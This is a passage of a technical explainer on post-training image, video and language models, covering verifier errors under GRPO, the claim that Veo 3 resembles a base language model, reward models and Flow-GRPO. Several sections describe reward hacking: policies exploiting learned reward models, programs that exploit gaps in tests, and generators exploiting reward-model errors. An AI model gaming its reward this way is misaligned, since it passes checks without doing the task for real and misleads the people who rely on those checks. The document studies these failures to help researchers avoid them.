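A verifier can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. With GRPO, a single mistake can have a large effect because each output's reward changes the advantages of the whole group. In the example above, the first and fourth outputs were correct and both had an advantage of +1. If the verifier wrongly rejects the fourth, its advantage becomes −0.58, and training makes a correct solution less likely. The first output's advantage rises to +1.73, so training pushes the model more strongly towards whichever form of answer the verifier accepts.

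These false negatives are common when a simple program compares answers, because people can write the same number as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%. DeepSeek-AI used algebra software to compare mathematical expressions when it selected solutions for fine-tuning. Where rules weren't enough, it sometimes gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the model's output, and asked whether the output was correct. A learned verifier like this handles different wordings better, but it can make its own mistakes.

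Accepting a wrong output can be worse. If one output in a group of 16 passes the check and the rest fail, its advantage is +3.87. On a hard problem, a program that exploits a gap in the tests may well be the only one to pass, so training would reinforce it strongly. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, described above, a reward based on only two simple tests produced programs that were harder to read and barely more likely to be correct. Partial credit can also reward wrong programs, because one that always prints zero may pass a few tests without solving the problem.

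Better tests reduce both kinds of error. For several thousand competition problems with no public tests, DeepSeek-AI had a language model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek-AI then removed any test that a known correct solution failed, and selected from the rest tests that exposed errors in known incorrect solutions. This works well for competition problems because thousands of people have submitted solutions to them, but most real software has no such collection of solutions.

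A correct answer can also come from wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues read every solution with a correct answer to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The trained model answered six of these problems correctly at least once, but for two of the six, none of its solutions had valid reasoning. A verifier that checks only the answer rewards these solutions as much as sound ones. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. DeepSeek-AI trained on 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, where a random guess gets the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

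Many requests, such as those for a short story or tactful advice, have no answer that a program can reliably check. Developers can write a rubric that breaks the request into smaller questions, such as whether the advice mentions a particular risk, but a person or a model still has to answer most of them. For general requests, DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3. It had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. These precautions reduce known biases, but the policy could still exploit the reward model. DeepSeek-AI found that training with learned preference rewards for longer could lead to such reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

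## The claim that video generators are where language models were before instruction tuning

Video generators may already have abilities that post-training could make reliable. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue this for Veo 3, a Google video generator, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They write that, on the tasks they tested, Veo 3 is "akin to a pre-trained language model" before instruction tuning and RLHF. They expect that post-training with automatic verifiers and methods that use more computation per request would both improve it. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Veo.

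Wiedemer and colleagues also suggest that video could help with visual problems, just as written reasoning helps language models. In chain of thought, a language model works through a problem in text and can use each step in the next one. A video can show a solution developing over time, such as a ball rolling through a maze. They call this a "chain of frames".

### The Veo 3 experiments

Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 an image, which became the first frame, and a written instruction. For a maze, they asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the white path to a green circle without entering the black walls. They did not train the model further. They generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. They made 12 videos for each of 62 tasks, 744 in all, and judged these by eye. The rest were for seven tasks that they measured more systematically.

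In four of the 62 tasks, Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 videos, solved a small Sudoku in eight, led a mouse through a maze to some cheese in two, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. The researchers take any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. But 12 videos give only a rough estimate of the success rate. One success in 12 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 38%.

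The table shows results for six of the seven measured tasks. The seventh was image editing, which three people rated.

| Task | Who or what scored it | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges in photographs | Program | 0.77, best of 10 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Colouring in separate objects | Program | 0.74, best of 10 | 0.73 for Google's image model Nano Banana |
| Lining up the animals in a picture | Program | up to 93% within 10 attempts | 69% for random guesses |
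| Solving 5×5 mazes | Program | 78% within 10 attempts | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern | Program | 48% on shapes and 68% on random patterns, one attempt, best prompt | 8% and 4% with the worst prompts |
| Visual analogies with reflection or rotation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | below chance, one attempt | 33% for random guesses |

Some of Veo 3's behaviour resembles that of a base language model. Its results depend heavily on the prompt, as GPT-3's did. It also tends to keep animating a scene after it has solved the task, which can spoil the final frame, much as GPT-3 often kept writing when it should have stopped. Wiedemer and colleagues found that giving Veo 3 something harmless to animate, such as a spinning colour wheel, helped.

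The prompts that worked best fit the comparison less well. A base language model should do best with a prompt that reads like the start of a document containing the answer. For a video generator, the nearest equivalent is a description of footage that might exist. One of the ten prompts for the symmetry task described a time-lapse of a professional pixel artist drawing a symmetrical pattern, and it scored 8% on familiar shapes. A direct instruction to reflect the pattern scored 48%, so the system already treats some prompts as instructions rather than as descriptions of footage.

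### The argument for post-training

The case for post-training has three steps:

1. Pre-training on a broad range of videos gives the generator abilities that nobody specifically trained it for, though it shows them unreliably.
2. The generator succeeds more often when it gets more attempts, so its outputs already include correct solutions.
3. Training that rewards those solutions should make them more likely, until the generator usually succeeds on the first attempt.

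Wiedemer and colleagues stress that ten attempts consistently did better than one, with no sign of a plateau. The improvement alone is weak evidence, because pass@k can't fall as $k$ increases. In the animal task, a program counted the separate shapes in the last frame, and the right number was between one and nine. A model that guessed at random in that range would be right at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time.

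The maze results are more informative, because a random path would rarely reach the goal. Suppose all the mazes are equally hard, the attempts are independent, and each succeeds with probability $p$. Then

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.78, \qquad p = 1 - 0.22^{1/10} \approx 0.14$$

So Veo 3 would solve a 5×5 maze on about one attempt in seven. The same calculation gives about 1.5% per attempt for Veo 2, which solved 14% of the mazes within ten attempts.

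If some mazes are harder than others, the average success rate per attempt must be higher than 14%. At the other extreme, Veo 3 might solve 78% of the mazes every time and the rest never. The pass@10 score would be the same, but training on these mazes would provide no learning signal, because every group of attempts would be all correct or all wrong. The true pattern is somewhere in between, since Veo 3 did solve more mazes when given extra attempts.

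A success rate of 14% is high enough for reinforcement learning to start. With GRPO and 16 attempts per maze, only about 9% of groups would contain no correct video, compared with 79% at Veo 2's success rate of 1.5%. So the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 matters more for post-training than for someone who wants a maze solved on the first attempt.

### Finding the successful videos

At a success rate of 14%, a batch of ten maze videos would contain between one and two correct ones on average, and a person or a program has to identify them. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct videos and 20% of wrong ones. Only 42% of the videos it accepts would be correct. If it accepted just 1% of wrong videos, 94% would be. The verifier has to be very good at rejecting wrong videos because most of the videos are wrong.

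Wiedemer and colleagues checked their maze videos with a program that followed the red circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Researchers have since used automatic checks to train video models on mazes. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, the program that generates each maze also finds a valid path.

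The other scoring programs would make riskier rewards. The one for the animal task counts shapes on a white background without checking that they are animals, so a generator could get full reward by drawing dots. The edge-detection score counted Veo 3's correct outlines of leaves and tyres as errors because the human annotators had skipped them, so training on that score would teach the model to leave out real edges.

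Most of the 62 other tasks had no program to check the videos. The researchers themselves judged whether a video showed a person rolling a burrito properly or a robot picking up a hammer naturally. These judgements are reasonable for a first survey, but a computer can't produce them thousands of times as a training signal. So most of the evidence that Veo 3 has a wide range of abilities comes from tasks for which it is unclear how to build a verifier.

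#### Systematic errors

Selection also depends on errors varying from one attempt to the next. On the analogy task, Veo 3 was shown how one object changed and had to apply the same change to another. It handled changes of colour and size, but tended to reflect and rotate objects about the wrong axis. When Wiedemer and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts, accuracy on reflections and rotations fell with more attempts.

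This means majority voting can't fix such errors, but training with a verifier might. If a model gives the right answer 25% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting would almost always pick the wrong answer. Yet ten attempts would include a right answer 94% of the time, and a verifier with access to the answer could reward it. The analogy results can't show whether Veo 3 is in this position, because each question had only three options, so ten random guesses would include the right answer 98% of the time. Also, when the video showed no object, or the wrong kind, the researchers assigned it one of the three options at random.

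### What the tested system included

A language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo 3 generates the video, and Wiedemer and colleagues tested the two as one system. They accept that the rewriter, rather than Veo 3, probably solved the Sudoku. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, the rewriter uses Gemini to add details such as camera motions and sound effects. The added camera motions could lower scores on tasks that need a still camera.

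As a check, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the images from the maze, symmetry and robot-navigation tasks, and it couldn't reliably solve them. The rewriter therefore probably didn't work out the paths through the mazes. However, the check covered only a few key tasks. Turning the rewriter off would be a cleaner test, but Google Cloud documents how to do that only for Veo 2.

The rewriter also weakens the comparison with a base language model, because an assistant-like model is already interpreting the request. So does the way Google trained the generator. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes training on videos with captions at several levels of detail, written by Gemini models. Learning to produce a video that matches a text is some way towards instruction tuning, although most captions presumably describe a scene and don't set a problem.

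#### Possible training for appearance

Veo 3 may also have gone through some kind of preference training. Google reports filtering the training videos for quality and developing Veo "to maximize adherence to a user's request". It also notes a bias towards cinematic footage, with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports that human raters preferred Veo 3's videos to those of its main competitors.

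None of this shows that Google used RLHF. Filtered data could explain the cinematic style, and the human ratings in the model card are evaluations. Both documents mention "post-training" measures, but the examples they give are watermarks and filters on the finished videos. The phrase has the same meaning in Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a newer model. Google neither reports preference training for Veo 3 nor rules it out.

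Wiedemer and colleagues compare performance on their tasks, so their comparison could hold even if Google had trained Veo 3 on preferences for attractive footage. The case for verifiers could hold too, since language model developers often run RLVR after preference training. But preference training made language models' outputs less varied. If it did the same to a video generator, the model might produce unusual but correct solutions too rarely for a verifier to find them. Outsiders can't test this without a copy of the model from before any such training.

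### Later tests of reasoning in video models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion about a month later in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Their benchmark, MME-CoF (CoF stands for "chain of frame"), has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and medical images. Each model generated six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the videos from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table shows two of these scores and the overall average.

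| Model | Overall | Following the instruction | Visual stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling v1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2.43 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 1.41 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Veo 3.0 preview | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.89 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1.66 | 0.48 | 2.39 |
| Sora 2 | 1.72 | 0.59 | 2.32 |

The overall scores make the models look better than they are, because much of each total comes from stable, smooth pictures. Kling's videos were the most stable but almost never followed the instruction.

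Guo and colleagues also examined Veo 3's videos. The model could trace short paths, fold simple shapes and find objects that stood out. It failed on long paths with many branches, and in geometry it often drew a pleasing symmetrical figure instead of the lines the prompt asked for. Asked to move a cucumber, it once made a new one appear. They conclude that current video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own and that learned visual patterns drive their behaviour more than general principles do.

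This doesn't directly contradict Wiedemer and colleagues. MME-CoF averages over all six videos, so it measures reliability, which should be poor if video generators resemble base language models. The many prompts on which Veo 3 failed all six times are a bigger problem for the argument, because they show no sign of a hidden ability. But six attempts are too few to rule one out, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all six.

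The scores are also uncertain, because most categories have about five prompts and the judge is the same Gemini model that struggled with mazes in Wiedemer and colleagues' images. It may therefore miss wrong paths in maze videos.

Later benchmarks found a similar gap between appearance and correctness. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality, but only 1.6% of its results were correct. At that rate, most groups of 16 attempts would contain no correct result to reward. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six video models and found that performance varied strongly between structured problems, spatial tasks, patterns and physics. A single comparison with GPT-3 is therefore too coarse, because a model may be ready for verifier training on one kind of task and far from ready on another.

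*Thinking in Frames* (2026) reports that every model tested did worse as mazes grew from 3×3 to 6×6. Typical failures included crossing walls and pieces vanishing or jumping to another place. Small error rates per step add up over a long path, as they do in long mathematical solutions, so this decline doesn't necessarily mean that the models can't plan. Developers could therefore start training on short mazes and then move to longer ones.

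#### How video models settle on a solution

Guo and colleagues describe a chain of frames as a process in which each frame builds on the one before. Veo 3 doesn't literally work that way, because it is a diffusion model and denoises the frames together. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) found in *Video Models Reason Early* that video diffusion models solving mazes commit to a plan early in denoising. Much of the remaining computation presumably goes into rendering that plan, so "chain of frames" poorly describes how the model finds its answer, at least for mazes.

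Early commitment could reduce the compute needed for selection, since a system could abandon a bad plan before generating the full video. For longer mazes, Newman and colleagues start a new video from the last frame of a successful one. *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that can keep the opening frames of a video and regenerate only the rest, and an exact verifier that can detect failures during a solution as well as at the end. The verifier can do this because all five test domains are puzzles with fixed rules.

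## Fine-tuning image and video generators on examples and human preferences

If image and video generators resemble base language models, the stages that turned base models into assistants should also improve these generators. Researchers have adapted most of these stages to images and some to video, but none works without changes.

| Stage for language models | Counterpart for image or video generators | Main difference |
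|---|---|---|
| Imitating good responses | Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive images | The captions describe pictures and don't set tasks |
| Instruction tuning on many tasks | Training on an input image, an instruction and the resulting image | Such examples are scarce, so developers generate them with other models |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | The same, with images or videos in place of text | People judge looks as well as fit to the prompt |
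| PPO or GRPO | The same algorithms, applied to each denoising step | The probability of a finished image is hard to calculate |
| DPO | A version that compares denoising errors | The errors only approximate the probabilities |

Before fine-tuning, an image generator is also closer to what users want than a language model is. It learns from captioned pictures, so it responds to "a corgi in a hat" by drawing one, whereas GPT-3 often responded to a request with more requests. Supervised tuning can therefore focus on improving the pictures, or on teaching the generator to follow requests that don't describe a picture, such as "make it afternoon".

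### Tuning on a small set of images

Meta pre-trained an image generator called Emu on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on only 2,000 (Dai, Hou and colleagues, *Emu*, 2023). Automatic filters, some based on signals such as likes, first reduced billions of images to 200,000. Annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists in photography chose the final 2,000 for qualities such as composition, lighting and colour. The team then wrote a new caption for each image.

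Annotators found the tuned model's images more appealing than the pre-trained model's in 82.9% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts, and in 91.2% on prompts based on real users' requests. To see how many images the tuning required, the researchers compared versions of Emu with SDXL, a leading public model at the time. Emu won 24.8% of comparisons without tuning, 60.3% after tuning on 100 images, 63.2% after 1,000 and 67.0% after 2,000.

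Dai and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained model could already produce beautiful images and that tuning restricted it to them. Zhou and colleagues gave the equivalent explanation for LIMA, a language model. The jump in appeal after tuning on 100 images supports this, because so few images can't teach a model to draw everything that people ask for. The annotators judged appeal without seeing the prompts, so those figures measure only how the images look. In a separate comparison on the standard prompts, annotators thought the tuned model matched the prompt better 36.7% of the time and the pre-trained model 21.0%, and the rest were ties. Dai and colleagues suspect that this smaller gain came from the hand-written captions, because captions from the web are often inaccurate.

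As with InstructGPT, the loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. The team trained for at most 15,000 updates of 64 images each, or up to 480 passes through the data, and stopped while the loss was still falling. Further training would have made the model overfit and lose some of its range. Tuning also doesn't help with objects the model learned badly in pre-training, and the choice of pictures reflects one group's taste.

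### Following instructions to edit an image

Image editing is closer to instruction tuning in the usual sense, because the user gives an input and says what to do with it. The web has plenty of captioned pictures but few pairs that show the same scene before and after a described change. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, generated these pairs with other models:

1. People wrote an instruction and a new caption for each of 700 existing captions. For "girl with horse at sunset", the instruction was to change the background to a city.
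2. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples and had it write many more, which gave 454,445 in all.
3. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, drew a picture for each old and new caption. To keep the scene the same, the second picture reused attention patterns from the first for some of the denoising steps.
4. The right amount of reuse depends on the edit, so the system drew 100 pairs for each example with different amounts. It then kept those in which the change in the picture best matched the change in the caption.

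This resembles the Self-Instruct method for text. Brooks and colleagues then trained a copy of Stable Diffusion to produce the second picture from the first and the instruction. All the training pictures were synthetic, but the model could also edit real photographs.

During training, the researchers sometimes left out the input picture, the instruction or both. This lets the trained model estimate the noise with and without each input when it makes an edit, and exaggerate the difference, a technique called classifier-free guidance. One setting controls how closely the result follows the instruction, and another controls how much of the original picture it keeps. An editing model has to balance the two, because keeping too much of the original would prevent the requested change.

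Meta's *Emu Edit* (Sheynin, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) expanded the data to ten million examples of 16 tasks, including adding objects, changing the style, and vision tasks such as marking an object's outline. Filters removed 70% of the generated examples, so the researchers must have started with about 33 million. A single model trained on all the tasks did better than models trained on one task each, and the vision tasks improved its editing. FLAN and similar projects had found the same kind of transfer in language models.

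An instruction like "Change the sky to be gray" can leave the type of edit unclear, because it could mean repainting the sky or changing the light in the whole scene. Emu Edit therefore learns a vector for each task, and a language model chooses the vector that fits the user's request. To teach the model a new task, Sheynin and colleagues froze the network and trained only a new vector. On some tasks, a handful of examples gave results close to those of a specialist model trained on 100,000 examples. Changing one vector can't add much knowledge, so the network must already have had most of the knowledge those tasks needed.

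### Turning an image generator into a vision model

Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google (2026) used instruction tuning to test what an image generator has learned about the pictures it makes. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, they continued training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on data that included a very small proportion of vision tasks. They call the resulting model Vision Banana.

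The model gives its answers as pictures. For segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to an object), the prompt might ask the model to colour the skateboard pure yellow, and a program then finds the yellow pixels. For depth, each colour stands for a distance. A distance of $d$ metres maps to $1 - (1 + d/10)^{-2}$ on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so the first 10 metres take up three-quarters of the scale. A program can invert this formula to convert the colours back into metres.

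The table compares Vision Banana with specialist models. The first three rows give percentages on different measures of overlap or detection, and the last gives the share of pixels whose estimated distance is close to the true distance. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Vision Banana | Best specialist not trained on the benchmark's data | Best model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
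| Outlining the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Outlining every object of a named kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| Estimating distance (average of four datasets) | 0.929 | 0.918 | – |

The tuning did little harm to image generation. In comparisons with the original model, people preferred Vision Banana's pictures 53.5% of the time and its edits 47.8% of the time.

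Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already represented objects and distances internally, and that tuning mostly taught it an output format. This is plausible because the tuning used little new data and the results on unfamiliar benchmarks were strong. The depth result is the most impressive, because all the depth training data came from computer-generated scenes and the benchmarks use real photographs.

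The segmentation results need more caution. Google's own models labelled the training images, so Vision Banana may have learned part of the skill from those models. It also had help on some tests, such as SA-Co/Gold, where a Gemini model first decided whether the object was in the picture. Nano Banana Pro was not a base model in the sense used for language models, since it could already edit pictures on request. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a little tuning can make an image generator's knowledge usable, but it can't show which stage of the original training supplied that knowledge.

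### Reward models for images and video

Developers can train a reward model for images the same way they train one for text, by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to people's choices between two images for the same prompt.

Annotators spent two months judging images for 8,878 user-written prompts to provide training data for the reward model in *ImageReward* (2023). They rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. The rankings gave 136,892 pairwise comparisons, or about 15 per prompt, which is the number of pairs in a ranking of six images.

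According to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024), Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic, a web application where people choose between two generated images, and gathered more than half a million images from several generators. They used the choices to train a scoring model called PickScore. It is based on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Matching the text isn't enough by itself to make people prefer an image. *HPSv3* (2025) compared several automatic scores with people's rankings of image generators, and CLIP's scores agreed with the rankings least.

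The newer HPSv3 reward model predicted people's choices between two images 72.8% of the time on PickScore's test set, 85.4% on an older set of its own and 76.9% on its newest and hardest one. On the hardest set, its accuracy was 17.2% higher than PickScore's. Its ranking of generators had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ranking. Such a ranking can be very accurate even if the reward model is wrong about nearly a quarter of image pairs, because averaging over many images cancels most of the random errors. The errors can do more harm in training, because a generator can learn to exploit them. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which this happened.

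Videos are harder to compare because a clip can be better in one way and worse in another. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore splits people's preferences into appearance, motion and fit to the prompt. Suppose a nearly still clip scores 2 for appearance and −1 for motion, while a livelier clip scores 1 for both. With equal weights, the livelier clip wins by 2 to 1. If appearance counts three times as much as motion, the still clip wins by 5 to 4, and training would push the generator towards videos with little motion. Developers still have to choose the weights, but separate scores make that choice visible, whereas a single overall preference would hide it.

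### Making each denoising step a choice

PPO and GRPO use the ratio of an output's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. This ratio is hard to calculate for a diffusion model because many different sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture, and the picture's probability depends on all of them.

In 2023, Black and colleagues avoided this problem with a method called DDPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, credit them with treating denoising as a series of decisions. The situation is the current noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$, and the action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. Many diffusion samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, so the network's output sets the centre of a bell curve and the sampler draws the next image from around it. That gives every step a probability that is easy to calculate. The probability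 of the whole path from the starting noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$ is then a product, as it is for the tokens in a text:

$$p_\theta(x_{T-1}, \ldots, x_0 \mid x_T, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

This is the probability of one path to the picture, not of the picture itself, but it is enough for reinforcement learning. If the picture gets a high reward, training makes the steps that led to it more likely.

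Many recent image and video generators instead use flow models, which usually add no noise during generation, so the starting noise fully determines the picture. Each step has only one possible result, so training can't make that result more or less likely. The model also explores very little, because two pictures for the same prompt can differ only through their starting noise.

#### Adding noise to a flow model

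Flow-GRPO adds noise to each step and corrects for it. Let time $t$ run from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and let $v_\theta$ be the velocity that the network predicts. An ordinary step of size $h$ goes from $x_t$ to $x_t - h v_\theta$. The new step is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the original pure noise. The formula therefore removes some extra estimated noise to make room for the fresh noise. With the right amount of correction, the images at each time have the same overall distribution as before. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could see no difference in quality between pictures made with and without the added noise.

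Let $\mu_\theta$ be everything in the formula except the last term, and let $s = \sigma_t\sqrt{h}$. The next image now has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $s$ for each of its $D$ values:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-h} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{1}{(2\pi s^2)^{D/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_{t-h} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

When we divide the new policy's probability by the old one's, the first factor cancels. The ratio that PPO and GRPO use is therefore

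$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{\|x_{t-h} - \mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-h} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose a single value has $s = 0.1$, the old policy's mean was 0.50 and the sampler drew 0.60. If an update moves the mean to 0.52, the ratio is exp(0.18), or about 1.20, so the update has made this draw about 20% more likely. A real image has thousands of such values, and summing their exponents could make the ratio extreme. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* averages the exponents instead.

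The KL divergence from the reference model is also simple to calculate. For one step, it is $\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 / 2s^2$, the squared distance between the two means divided by twice the variance.

The rest works like GRPO for text. Liu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and compared each image's reward with the group's average. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every denoising step of an image then gets the same advantage. This is a crude way to assign credit, because if a picture has a good layout but ugly texture, the early steps that set the layout are penalized as much as the late ones.

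Generating images takes up much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and 40 afterwards. The 10-step images had flaws such as blurred details, but these affected the whole group, and GRPO only compares images within a group. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Too little noise slowed the model's improvement, and far too much made the images so bad that training failed.

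#### Training without step probabilities

Wallace and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO to diffusion models. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, starts with pairs of images that people have already compared. It adds noise to both images and measures how well the network estimates that noise. Let $e_\theta$ be the network's squared error, let $e_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's error, and write $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for $e_\theta - e_{\text{ref}}$ on the preferred and the rejected image. For a given noise level, the loss has the form

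$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(-k(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right]$$

where the constant $k$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. A lower error roughly corresponds to a higher probability, so training makes the network better at denoising the preferred image relative to the rejected one. Like the original DPO loss, this one can fall even if the model gets worse at both images, as long as it gets worse at the rejected one faster.

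Image values are continuous, unlike text tokens, so training can follow the reward's gradient back through an image to the generator. ImageReward's developers used this in reward feedback learning, which adjusts the generator directly to raise the score. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* that this method is prone to severe reward hacking. It also can't use a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, because gradients can't pass through the discrete tokens of that reasoning.

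### Results and published recipes

Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore's ratings. The first row of the table gives the score on this task's test prompts, and the other rows give scores on a separate set of varied prompts. All the scores are automatic, and higher is better.

| Measure | Before training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
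| PickScore, test prompts | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 |
| PickScore, varied prompts | 22.34 | 23.53 | 23.56 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.92 | 6.15 |
| Freedom from distortion (DeQA) | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

If PickScore's scores work like Bradley–Terry rewards, a gap of 1.59 between two images would mean that people choose the higher-scoring one 83% of the time. But this is the reward model's prediction, and the generator was trained to raise that model's scores, so human ratings would be better evidence. The other measures also rose, which is some reassurance, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures probably overlap with PickScore.

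The scores also don't show the main side effect, a loss of variety. Without the KL penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. With the penalty, training took longer but reached almost the same reward and kept the variety. Gao and colleagues had found that for language models the penalty did no more than stopping early. The two results don't quite conflict, because Gao and colleagues compared true reward at a given divergence, whereas Liu and colleagues looked at the pictures once training had reached a high reward. Still, keeping variety is a good reason to use the penalty when training image generators.

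Liu and colleagues also used PickScore to compare Flow-GRPO with two simpler methods, fine-tuning the generator on the best image in each group and running a version of DPO on the best and worst. Flow-GRPO did better than both. DPO came second when its training images came from a copy of the generator that was refreshed every 40 updates, and it did worse when they came only from the original model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh outputs helped language models too, but in their tests online DPO scored above GRPO. Which algorithm does better probably depends on the task and the settings.

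Preference training has become a core stage for text-to-image generators, according to Guo, Wu and colleagues, while work on image editors has mostly stopped at supervised tuning. They worked at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, and their recipe for editors, Edit-R1, shows how much of the labelling now comes from other models:

1. A vision-language model breaks each of 200,000 editing requests into separate checks on what should stay the same, what should change and whether the picture looks right.
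2. Several editing models carry out the requests, which gives about two million edited images with their checks.
3. Vision-language models write out an assessment of each image with a score. Another model selects the most accurate assessments, and the reward model learns to imitate them.
4. The reward model then goes through reinforcement learning on about 10,000 human comparisons. It writes several assessments of both images in a pair. If an assessment scores the preferred image above three of four scores for the other image, it gets a reward of 0.75.
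5. GRPO trains the image editor against the finished reward model.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model matched the reference judgements on 82.2% of a benchmark of edited images, outperforming both a 3-billion-parameter version and ByteDance's general vision-language models. Training against it improved two strong public editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. The recipe needs less than a tenth as many human comparisons as ImageReward, but the reward model may inherit mistakes from the models that generated its first examples. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that after the supervised stage, it sometimes counted an instruction to move an object as followed when the object had barely moved.

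### Sound and robot control

Developers can train flow models for speech and control in much the same way. Sun and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a text-to-speech model in *F5R-TTS*. Liu and colleagues explain that F5R-TTS got its step probabilities differently, by having the network predict a mean and a variance for the velocity, which meant retraining the pre-trained model. In control, the robot's situation replaces the prompt, and the flow model turns noise into an action instead of an image. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version of GRPO that covers both cases and describes ways to avoid calculating an action's probability. One of them, FPO, estimates the ratio between the new and old policies from their flow-matching losses, much as Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors. Others train the model to imitate its own sampled actions and give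 more weight to those with higher rewards.

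## Automatic verifiers for image generators

An image generator can produce pictures people like and still draw four giraffes when the prompt specifies three. A program can count the words in a text with one line of code, but to count giraffes it must first identify which pixels belong to a giraffe. Most image verifiers use a trained network for that step, and they differ in how much of the final judgment depends on the network.

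### Four ways to check a picture

Suppose the prompt is "two red stop signs to the left of a blue bus". The table shows how four kinds of verifier could check the generated image, starting with the one that relies least on learned judgement.

| Verifier | Learned parts | How it could check the picture | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel program | None | Count the separate red areas and compare their positions with the blue one | Accept two red balloons and a blue box |
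| Text reader | Recognising letters | Look for the word "STOP" twice | Accept the words on a plain wall |
| Object detector with rules | Finding objects and naming their colours | Find two stop signs and a bus, then compare their positions | Miss a bus drawn from an unusual angle |
| Vision-language model | The whole judgement | Answer "Are there two stop signs?", "Is the bus blue?" and so on | Miscount the signs |

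A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can check whether an image matches almost any prompt. A program that checks the pixels directly works for very few prompts, but its result doesn't depend on a neural network being right.

#### Text readers

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the letters in a picture into text, and a simple rule can compare that text with what the prompt asked for. Liu and colleagues used this check to train an image generator with Flow-GRPO. Every prompt asked for a sign with particular words on it, and the reward was

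$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

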